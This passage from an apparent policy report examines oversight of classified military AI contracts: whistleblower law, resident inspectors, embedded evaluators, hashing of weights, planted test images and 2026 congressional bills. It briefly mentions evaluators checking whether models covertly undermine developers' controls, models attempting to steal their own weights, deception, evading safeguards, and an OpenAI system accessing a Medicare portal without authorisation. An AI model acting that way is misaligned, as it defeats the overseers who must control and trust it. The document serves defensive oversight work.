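Journalists can sometimes raise an alarm, but slowly. The Intercept published the contract documents more than a year after the companies signed the original agreements. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a similar request for documents about a generative AI company that an Air Force laboratory had paid more than $100,000. The Air Force sent back whole pages of redactions.

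Between audits, oversight depends on the contractor's own staff. If three engineers know about a fault and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it outside the company in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 27%. If fear of reprisal cuts each engineer's chance to 2%, that falls to about 6%.

### The NSA's Trailblazer programme

Insiders warned about Trailblazer, a system that the NSA began developing around 2000 to sift digital communications. Contractors did much of the work. In September 2002, three retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on the system. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House intelligence committee, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, gave the investigators information.

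The complainants were not neutral, since Binney and Loomis had worked on ThinThread, a much cheaper system that the NSA had passed over. But the inspector general's classified report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), largely supported them. It concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently, and that the system it chose might prove less capable, slower to build and considerably more expensive.

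The warning therefore worked, though slowly. The investigation took more than two years, and the NSA did not abandon Trailblazer until 2006, after spending what press accounts put at over $1 billion. The public saw a heavily redacted version of the report only in 2011. According to the report, many of the people interviewed had asked the investigators not to identify them because they feared reprisals from management.

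In July 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of all four complainants while investigating press leaks about a secret surveillance programme. Prosecutors never charged any of them. Agents searched Drake's home that November. He had also spoken to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. In 2011 they dropped all ten charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service.

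The government said it was pursuing leaks, and talking to a reporter is legally very different from talking to an inspector general. But John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had helped expose the complainants to the Justice Department. Whether or not he is right, an engineer considering a complaint today could reasonably notice that the official channel led to a useful report and that the FBI later searched everyone who had used it.

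### Protection for contractor staff

Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code now bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste, abuse of authority, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who manage the contract or a responsible manager at their own company, among others. The department can order a company to reinstate an employee with back pay. An employee who gets no relief can sue and request a jury trial.

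The protection has several gaps for a classified AI programme. The most obvious is that section 4701 excludes disclosures that employees of intelligence agencies' contractors make about those agencies' activities. A separate provision in title 50 has covered these employees since 2018, but it leaves enforcement to the President and gives them no comparable way to get a jury trial. An engineer who builds the same image-recognition model for the Army and for an intelligence agency could have quite different rights depending on which version has the fault they report.

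The type of agreement may also matter. Section 4701 refers to contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and a company with an other transaction agreement might argue that it is none of these. A court could well reject that argument, but an engineer would have to risk their job before the court ruled.

The law also protects reports of some faults better than others. If a contractor knowingly reports false test results to get paid, an engineer who speaks up is probably reporting a violation of law. If the model does badly in fog and the agreement never mentioned fog, nobody has broken a rule. The engineer would have to argue that the omission amounted to gross mismanagement or posed a specific danger to the public, and might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

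The statute does not authorise anyone to give classified information to a person who isn't cleared for it, so an engineer on a special access programme who wants to report a problem must find someone who can lawfully hear the details. That rules out many legislators' aides. The inspector general can usually hear them, but the Secretary of Defense has the power to stop a sensitive investigation.

A company or agency can end an engineer's career without a formal dismissal, because an engineer who loses a clearance cannot do classified work for any employer. Congress has prohibited officials from removing clearances in retaliation, and contractor staff can appeal within the executive branch. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions. An employee removed from a programme's access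 list may find it even harder to prove why, since managers can say the programme no longer needs them.

### What probably goes unwatched

Costs are fairly well watched between audits. The programme office knows what it has paid, and a contractor that overspends on ordinary work must eventually ask for more money or absorb the loss.

Security also has continuous checks. The Defense Department screens clearance holders against criminal, financial and other records throughout the year, and cleared companies must report security incidents and worrying information about their staff. These checks can fail, as spy scandals have shown, but someone is responsible for running them and has rules to apply.

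Faults in model behaviour are different because evidence of them often never appears. Users will notice if a model stops working or produces nonsense. They are much less likely to notice that a targeting aid misses one disguised launcher in eight, because they may never learn that the missed launchers were there. The company's classifiers detect forbidden requests and its briefings describe models in general, so neither is likely to reveal such a fault. Until somebody runs a proper test, the chance of discovering it in any given month may be close to zero.

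A model's training history probably gets the least scrutiny. Users of the finished system cannot tell whether the contractor trained it on the test images, and the programme office may never have had the files. Only the contractor's engineers are likely to know, so discovering such a fault depends almost entirely on their willingness to speak.

The general claim is too strong, but it is nearly true of these last two subjects. The ranking is more certain than any estimate of the gap's size. It follows largely from who can observe what. GAO's cases are consistent with the ranking, although most of them come from civilian agencies. Outsiders cannot rule out a classified instruction that requires constant testing on some networks. OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section might give officials the model's full logs. If it does, the gap there would depend on whether anyone had the time and training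 to read them.

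## Safeguards inside the programme

The Defense Department could find many of these unwatched faults sooner, without a new law, by requiring inspectors, records and tests in its agreements with contractors. Other transaction agreements make this easier because the two sides can negotiate most of the terms. A contractor can still refuse a term or charge for it, and the department has to want to find the faults. Other industries and agencies have tried most of these measures, with mixed results.

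### Resident inspectors

A resident inspector works full time at the site being inspected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear power in the United States, has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It has long kept at least two at each site and moved each after seven years at most. Section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, once they have met the security and safety rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

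A resident inspector at an AI contractor could learn things that nobody writes down. An inspector who attends the weekly meeting where engineers choose which errors to fix will probably hear, for example, that a model did badly in fog. Posting two inspectors has a modest direct cost in salaries and desks, and adds two names to the access list.

Nobody can count the accidents that resident inspectors at nuclear plants have prevented, but one of their failures is well documented. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were on site. GAO found in 2004 that the inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them. The regulator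 had also inspected the plant less because it considered the owner a good performer. Juries later convicted two of the plant's former engineers of misleading the regulator.

An AI inspector would have a harder job than a reactor inspector, because a model trained on its test images looks like any other model, whereas corrosion leaves visible deposits. The work also doesn't have to happen in one place, as it does at a reactor. A contractor can train a model in a data centre three states away and pay a subcontractor to label the images, so an inspector with only office space and building access might see very little. The agreement should therefore give resident inspectors accounts on the engineers' computer systems.

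### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have begun to admit outsiders on similar terms. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to host independent evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a White House accord that month. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the pledge is voluntary.

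Anthropic was the first to act. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it set out to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (how their parts fit together). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly.

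METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic was an early test of these terms. Anthropic redacted it heavily, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see which conclusions they had to take on trust. A classified audit could include a similar table for officials who receive only a summary.

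OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors may receive source code, training data and monitoring records if their evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assignments are narrow:

| Team | Assignment | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls | It cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
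| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | It covers one run, and METR had proposed a much broader survey |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

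It is hard to call this employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the teams seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members too. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

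In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a defence overseer, the rule about staff conversations would be the most damaging term to copy, because it lets the inspected party control what an auditor can report from the lead engineer. Apollo did secure a useful counterweight, the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

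Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another weak point. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

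None of the published assignments appears to cover a classified deployment. The companies could not arrange that alone, because only the government can grant a clearance or a place on an access list. Anthropic's exclusion of customer data also seems to cover anything officials type into a model. The evaluators could still help indirectly, because a company usually adapts a commercial model for a closed network, and a fault from the original training may well survive the move. A programme office could ask for the unredacted findings about the commercial model before accepting the classified version, though those findings would not cover the adaptation.

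### A standing team of cleared auditors

A resident inspector may know a contractor well but not know how to test a model. A standing team of technical auditors could supply that skill. Its members would hold clearances, stay on the access lists of several programmes and move between them. They could retrain a copy of a model to find out what it can do, or search the model's training files for test images. They would also remember what had gone wrong in the last programme they audited.

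The main difficulty in setting up a new audit team is hiring people for it. The Pentagon's responsible AI division is already short of staff, and GAO reported that the department was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing", according to KJZZ. That division does a different job, but an audit team would want many of the same people.

The NSA might be able to lend cleared technical staff, since it presumably has more of them than most agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency is taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. It would be a reasonably independent auditor of an Army programme, but not of one of its own.

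Even a skilled team can have too much to read. Mother Jones reported that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit team that relies on such tools needs time to check the output, and a two-week visit might be too short.

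### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that nobody can both change a model and approve the change. An engineer who wants to replace the model on a live network would submit the new version, and a second person who reports to different managers would have to approve it before the system accepted it. This prevents a lead engineer from quietly deploying an untested version. It also creates a dated list of changes, which auditors can use to see when the last audit went out of date.

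The NSA adopted a similar rule in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its systems, leaked a huge number of documents. The agency began to require two people for certain sensitive actions by administrators.

If approval takes two days and the contractor makes 50 changes a year, the rule will add 100 days of waiting in total, though engineers can do other work meanwhile. They will also want an emergency route for urgent repairs, which a dishonest engineer could misuse. A sensible compromise is to permit emergency changes but automatically send each one to the auditors.

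The greater danger is a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an engineer tries to make an improper change. If the reviewer stops 90% of such attempts, the chance that one gets through falls to 0.1%. If the reviewer is busy and approves 95% of them unread, the chance is 0.95%, and managers may think the programme is safer than it is. The reviewer therefore needs to understand the model and have time to examine it. An AI tool could help, but if engineers use the same model to write and review a change, a mistake may go unnoticed in both steps.

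### Records outside the contractor's control

Auditors often find that evidence is missing or that the contractor could have edited it. The programme could avoid this by having the contractor's systems send a copy of each training log, test result and saved model to a store that a separate government office controls. The contractor could add to the store but not delete from it.

Storage space is unlikely to be a problem. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving a copy every week would need about 10 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large hard drive. Guarding the copies would cost more, because a thief who broke in could steal every version at once.

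The store holds only the records sent to it, so an engineer could run an informal test on a separate computer and send nothing, or send the file for a different training run. Automatic copying makes this harder because staff would have to explain any gap in the log. A resident inspector could also ask why the computing bill shows 60 training runs when the store has records for only 52.

Companies that build commercial models will probably refuse to hand over their weights and training data, but they could deposit a fingerprint of each file instead.

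### What a hash can and cannot prove

A computer calculates this fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from a file's contents. SHA-256, a US government standard, turns any file, from a single word to all of a model's weights, into a string of 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

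Suppose auditors test a model in March, calculate the hash of its weights and keep it somewhere the contractor cannot reach. In September, a resident inspector calculates the hash of the file on the live network. If the two match, the weights on the network are the ones the auditors tested. If they differ, somebody has changed the file. The change may be innocent, since engineers often compress weights to make a model run faster, but the auditors would know to ask why it was made.

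A match shows that the model in use is the one that was audited, not that it is safe. If the auditors failed to notice in March that the model mistakes tractors for tanks, a match in September confirms only that the same flawed model is still running.

The check also covers only hashed files, so the inspector should include the model's instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights. A dishonest contractor could rig the computer to display the March result, or keep an approved file on the disk while running another one. The inspector therefore needs a trusted program to calculate the hash and some assurance that the hashed file is the one running.

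Hashes can protect old records too. If each day's log includes the hash of the previous day's log, anyone who changes an entry from January would have to alter every later log to make the hashes match. An auditor who has kept only yesterday's hash could still detect the change. A company that deposits the hash of its training data today also can't give auditors a cleaned-up version next year without being caught. But the deposit proves only that the company had that file, not that it trained the model on it.

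### Verification built into AI chips

Some researchers want chips to show what a computer has run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options, based on a workshop held in August 2024. For a classified programme, the most useful would be a chip that produces a verifiable report of the data, training techniques or amount of computing behind a model. Similar hardware might let auditors run sophisticated tests on a model without direct access to its weights. If it worked, auditors would no longer have to trust the contractor's computer to report which file it was using, as they must when they rely on a hash.

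The survey's other proposals fit classified work less well. They would limit how many chips can work together, report where chips are, or stop chips from running without a licence. Their main purpose is to control very large training runs and catch smugglers. A contractor might be able to train a model that finds missile launchers on a few dozen chips, too few for anyone to notice. A chip that reported its location could also give away a secret site.

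O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is unfinished. They list physical tampering, leaks of confidential data, cost and the long lead time for new hardware as open problems, and they want the chips to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. Some chips already have protected areas that can sign a report about the software inside them. In 2025, however, academics showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several such systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. A dishonest contractor would usually have that access, because the servers are in its building.

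Experts think the work is worth doing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and related fields which areas of AI security were most important. Protected computing ranked fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. Three of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells audits, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The ranking measures importance rather than readiness, so a programme that starts next year should not depend on these chips. An inspector with a trusted laptop can already do a cruder version of the job.

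### Unannounced tests

An unannounced test catches a contractor that prepares its model for scheduled audits, and can also show how the system performs on an ordinary day. The cheapest method is to feed the live system planted examples whose correct answers only the testers know. Airport security agencies test screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose an agreement allows a targeting aid to miss 2% of disguised launchers, but the version in service misses 12.5%, a fault that users might not notice for years. Testers plant 40 new images of disguised launchers in a month and raise an alarm if the model misses three or more. They would catch the faulty model about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time for a model that meets the standard.

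Somebody has to collect those images and confirm what they show, which could mean flying a drone over real launchers under nets. The contractor must not receive the images, because it could train on them, so the testers need new ones each time. The testers also have to remove every planted image before anyone can act on it, because a soldier firing at a launcher that exists only in a test would be much worse than a missed audit.

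A tip-off can spoil a surprise visit. Planted images avoid this problem because they require no visit, but they can only test for faults that the testers have thought of.

### Payments that depend on audits

The government can give a contractor a reason to cooperate by withholding part of each payment until the auditors are satisfied, but it must avoid rewarding concealment. The A-12 contractors hid delays partly because their payments depended on progress, and a bonus for a clean audit would similarly reward an engineer for hiding a fault.

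It would be better to make payment depend on the contractor's openness with auditors. The programme office could hold back 5% of each payment until the auditors confirm that they received the records, computer accounts and interviews the agreement promised. The contractor would then lose money for obstructing the auditors, but not for letting them find a problem.

Deductions for faults need a different scale. Suppose a contractor discovers a fault and will lose $5 million if the auditors find it. With one audit a year and a 20% chance of detection, silence costs the contractor an expected $1 million over the year, and it will report the fault only if reporting costs less than that. With monthly checks that each have a 50% chance of detection, silence costs an expected $4.4 million within three months. The government could then deduct $2 million for a reported fault, and reporting would still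 cost the contractor less than silence. Frequent checks therefore both find faults and encourage the contractor to report them.

This works only if the department is willing to withhold the payment. A commander who needs the model next week will press the programme office to release it. The contractor will also charge more to cover the risk, particularly if it thinks the auditors often raise false alarms.

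### Redesigning a yearly audit

These measures work best together. In the earlier example, a contractor is paid $90 million to build a model that finds disguised missile launchers. Suppose the work lasts three years. At first, auditors visit once a year and have a 20% chance of finding any given problem on each visit, so a problem stays hidden for an average of 54 months, which is longer than the whole programme.

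| Months between checks | Detection probability | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 54 months |
| 12 | 0.5 | 18 months |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 months |

To reach the last row, the programme would need people who are always available. British researchers gave their auditing team 160 person-hours in the sandbagging experiment. If each monthly check takes as long, 12 checks take 1,920 hours, slightly more than one person's working year. The work requires several skills, so three auditors might share it and cover two similar programmes in the rest of their time. With two resident inspectors and someone to look after the records, the regime might look like this:

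| Role | Full-time posts | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 2 | The site, team meetings, error logs, a list of every change to the model, and any engineer they want to interview |
| Technical auditors | About 1, shared among three people | The training files, a copy of the weights that they may retrain, and computing power and AI tools on the closed network |
| Records custodian | About half | The protected store, with no power to alter what is in it |

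If each full-time post costs $300,000 a year, including clearances and overheads, and computing costs another $450,000, the total is about $1.5 million, or 5% of the government's annual spending on the contract. These prices are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were twice as high. For the 2025 AI agreements, with about $2 million initially committed to each, a year of the same inspections would cost nearly as much as the work being inspected. Small agreements would have to share inspectors or use only planted images and hashes.

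The 50% detection probability is optimistic. The automated auditor in the AuditBench experiment did better than that only with help from a second AI model, so detection would depend heavily on the tools available on the closed network. But most of the reduction in delay comes from checking monthly. Even if each check were as weak as the yearly audit, the mean delay would fall to four and a half months.

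A bigger worry is that 12 similar checks can all miss the same problem. The team should therefore vary them, for example by planting images one month, comparing training data with test images the next and interviewing engineers in the third. If a fifth of problems escaped every monthly check, and a thorough yearly audit had a 50% chance of finding each of them, the mean delay for all problems would be about 4.8 months. That is longer than 1.5 months, but less than a tenth of the original delay.

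Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, a sound programme has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The contractor should be able to ask a different auditor to repeat the check before it loses any money.

All of these people should report to someone other than the programme manager, who could otherwise play down their warnings as the A-12's manager did. The department could have them report to its operational test office and send a copy of each finding to the inspector general.

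### Closeness and secrecy

Inspectors who share a building with engineers may come to like them, trust them and hope to work for them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its president's request and found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up.

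Inspectors on site are still useful despite this danger. If familiarity made them so lax that their chance of finding a problem at each monthly check fell from 50% to 20%, they would still find it in four and a half months on average. A resident inspector who finds a problem and keeps quiet is a much bigger threat, because other officials will assume that somebody is watching. The technical auditors are a partial safeguard, since they answer to different managers and have less time to make friends on site. A two-year ban on working for the contractor after leaving the post would also help, though some good candidates would then turn the post down.

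Rotating overseers makes them less likely to grow too close to the programme's staff, but it also means more people learn the secret. Suppose a programme has five oversight posts for ten years, and everyone who has ever held one has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak each year, including after they leave. If each person stays for two years, 25 people learn the secret and the chance of at least one leak over the decade is about 14%. If each stays for five years, ten people learn it and the chance is about 7%. The nuclear regulator's seven-year limit would reduce the risk of a leak a little further, but residents could grow too close to the staff in that time. About four years seems reasonable for residents. The technical auditors can stay longer because they see each contractor less often.

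The programme can also limit what each person learns. Clubic reported that Anthropic's METR team works separately even from METR colleagues who deal with the company on other projects. A classified programme could let testers see images and scores but not the model's design, and let the records custodian handle hashes without opening the files.

Accurate classification would help as well. An Air Force notice to industry in August 2026 referred to high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In October the Deputy Secretary ordered a trial of AI tools meant to improve classification. If a table of monthly error rates is marked Top Secret only because it came from a Top Secret network, an auditor with a lower clearance cannot read it, and the programme has to find another auditor from a very short list.

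## Safeguards set by law

A department that doesn't want inspectors will not write them into its agreements, so Congress may have to require them. Members introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. The bills differ most in whether an overseer would have the right to inspect the training files itself or would have to rely on the contractor to notice a problem, decide that it counts and report it.

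The probabilities of those conditions multiply. Suppose a contractor has a 50% chance of noticing a fault within a year and a 60% chance of then deciding it must report the fault, and the department has a 90% chance of passing the report to Congress. Congress would have only a 27% chance of hearing about the fault. Inspectors with a 50% chance of finding it would do better on their own, and using both reporting and inspection would raise the chance to about 64% if the two worked independently.

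### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026. The bill would require a very senior official to approve each "high-consequence" use of AI before the military relied on it in operations. Such uses include support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations that affect outside systems, and analysis of people inside the United States.

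An official ranked no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that the department had done realistic tests and a legal review, recorded the system's known limitations, and arranged for logging and continuous monitoring. An auditor who later examined a model that finds missile launchers, for example, would therefore have a signed document to start from. But the official who signed it would work for the department buying the model, and would know mostly what the programme office and the contractor had put in the file.

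The Secretary of Defense would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would summarise the testing, which is more than the existing law on special access programmes requires. However, the duty would apply to the first deployment of a "category" of application. On a literal reading, a second targeting aid would not require a notice. Even the first might not, because the department could argue that it deployed this category long ago. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* quotes the head of US Central Command saying that his forces already use AI to sift data in the conflict with Iran.

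The third part of the bill would make AI companies report incidents:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or an attempt at it, including by the model itself | 72 hours after discovery |
| A foreign adversary's attempt to reach sensitive information or systems | 72 hours after discovery |
| A compromised supply chain, or poisoned or improperly altered training data, filters or test systems | 72 hours after discovery |
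| A serious vulnerability or hidden backdoor | 7 days after discovery |
| Concerning behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action | 7 days after discovery |
| Anything else the Secretary thinks needs timely notice | None stated |

The Secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, so legislators should hear of an incident within 10 to 14 days of the contractor discovering it. But a company can take a long time to discover an incident. OpenAI took one to three months to notice that its system had accessed Australia's Medicare portal, and no deadline in the bill would have shortened that delay.

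The bill might also not cover the case of the contractor that trained its model on test images. Nobody stole anything or altered the data without permission, and the model isn't deceiving anyone, so the contractor's lawyers could conclude in good faith that there was nothing to report. The bill requires the department to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents, and the department could easily fix this problem by including "training on test data" as an example.

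The reporting rules cover any contract "or other agreement", so they extend to other transaction agreements. But they apply only to suppliers of frontier models, the large models that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. A small company's image-recognition model could fall outside them. The bill requires each report to go to a list of offices that includes the department's AI office, its acquisition chief and Cyber Command. The list doesn't include the inspector general, the operational test office or GAO, though the Secretary could add the first two, and perhaps GAO.

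None of the bill's eight sections gives Congress, GAO or an inspector general a right to enter a site, question an engineer or examine a model. The bill requires logs good enough "to support oversight", which would leave more evidence for an inspector to find, but the inspector would still need permission under existing laws.

The bill would ban most autonomous weapons, but the Secretary could ask Congress to authorise a particular one for three years by joint resolution. This would also give Congress a strong power, because legislators who can refuse a weapon can demand evidence before they approve it, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. It is unclear how this would work for a secret system. The resolution must specifically name the weapon and its mission, yet the bill's prescribed wording identifies the weapon only by the date of the Secretary's request.

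### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697 six days later. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to pick, rank or engage targets. Its checks start earlier than Gillibrand's. Before formal development begins, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman would have to verify together that the design leaves a commander in control, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have reviewed the system. A similar group would have to verify this again before the military fielded the weapon.

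A review before development could decide which records the contractor must keep while there is still time to keep them. It would achieve less for a commercial model that is already trained.

The HALO Act would also fix two of the lapses that GAO documented. It would require testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so a service could not avoid tests by using the faster middle tier. The department's AI office would also have to turn the 2020 ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements", so an auditor could call a departure from them a breach.

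The two bills have similar provisions on access. The HALO Act would require designers, as far as possible, to use technologies and data sources that department staff with the right clearance can access and audit. Staff of the inspector general and the test office arguably count, but GAO and Congress plainly do not. Gillibrand's bill sets a similar condition for the weapons it permits, but requires only that "relevant personnel" be able to audit them as far as practicable. If "data sources" includes training data, these rules are the closest either bill comes to a right of access. However, they cover only how weapons are built. Neither bill limits the Secretary's power to forbid an audit, and if the Secretary used it, the rules would be of little use to auditors.

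After fielding each system, the department would have to monitor it continuously, as far as possible, for changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. The test office would keep a central record of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour.

The rules on auditability, continuous monitoring and advance review have wide exceptions. They do not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, or a system whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. The launcher-finding model would probably fall under the last exception, although soldiers might fire at whatever it finds. The testing rules have no such exception, so the department might still have to test the model if it counted as part of a weapon system.

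Congress would get five regular reports a year, sent to the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees of both chambers. The most useful would be a twice-yearly list of fielded systems that the department cannot certify as compliant, with its reasons for keeping them. The department would compile the list itself, so a weapon it had wrongly certified would not appear on it.

Two passages of the bill need redrafting. The Secretary must "immediately cease all use" of any existing system that fails an initial review, but the plan for fixing the system may include a justification for continued use. The bill also provides confidential channels for people who report concerns about AI, but makes an exception for "significant misconduct, including violations of law". This is an ordinary exception if it refers to misconduct by the person making the report. If it refers to the misconduct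 being reported, an engineer who exposed a crime could lose confidentiality when they most need it.

### Where the bills stand

The Senate referred both bills to its Armed Services Committee. Unless they become law, they will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The committee put a different text into the annual defence bill, which it finished drafting on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that text mostly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would write the department's existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law, require records of how systems select targets, and set up a repository for reports of incidents and near misses. It would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch nuclear weapons, but it omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The article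 describes no new right for outsiders to inspect these systems. The test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, yet the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

The full House has passed its own version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the House committee's text would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Those limits could then cover the kind of targeting aid that the HALO Act exempts.

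The bill has had more trouble in the Senate, where a motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46 in July, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on a negotiated version was under way. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain, so the AI provisions might become law within weeks or not at all.

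Gillibrand has tried again with a Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana. Their bill, S. 5601, would require large AI contractors to tell the department how they protect their models, who can access the weights, and how the models have evaded safeguards. The contractors would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). The bill covers only companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that have also either spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026).

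The AI agreements of 2025 would meet the first test if their $200 million ceilings count, but not if only the $2 million initially committed counts. Either way, the provision gives only another right to information. But a regular certificate gives an executive a reason to ask the engineers what has changed, and the government could hold the company accountable for a false one. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June is weaker, since it would only have the Secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats.

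Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need 290 and 67 to override a veto if every member voted. New rules will therefore need either Republican support or a place in a defence bill that the President wants to sign. Defence companies will also influence the outcome. Dozens of AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million on lobbying, on all subjects, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

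### Deeks's framework statute and joint committee

Ashley Deeks, who described the double black box, wants Congress to pass a framework statute for national security AI, which would set out who must approve a class of actions and who must be told about them, without ruling on each case. Her model is the law on covert action, secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. That law requires the President to approve each operation in a written "finding" and normally to inform the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

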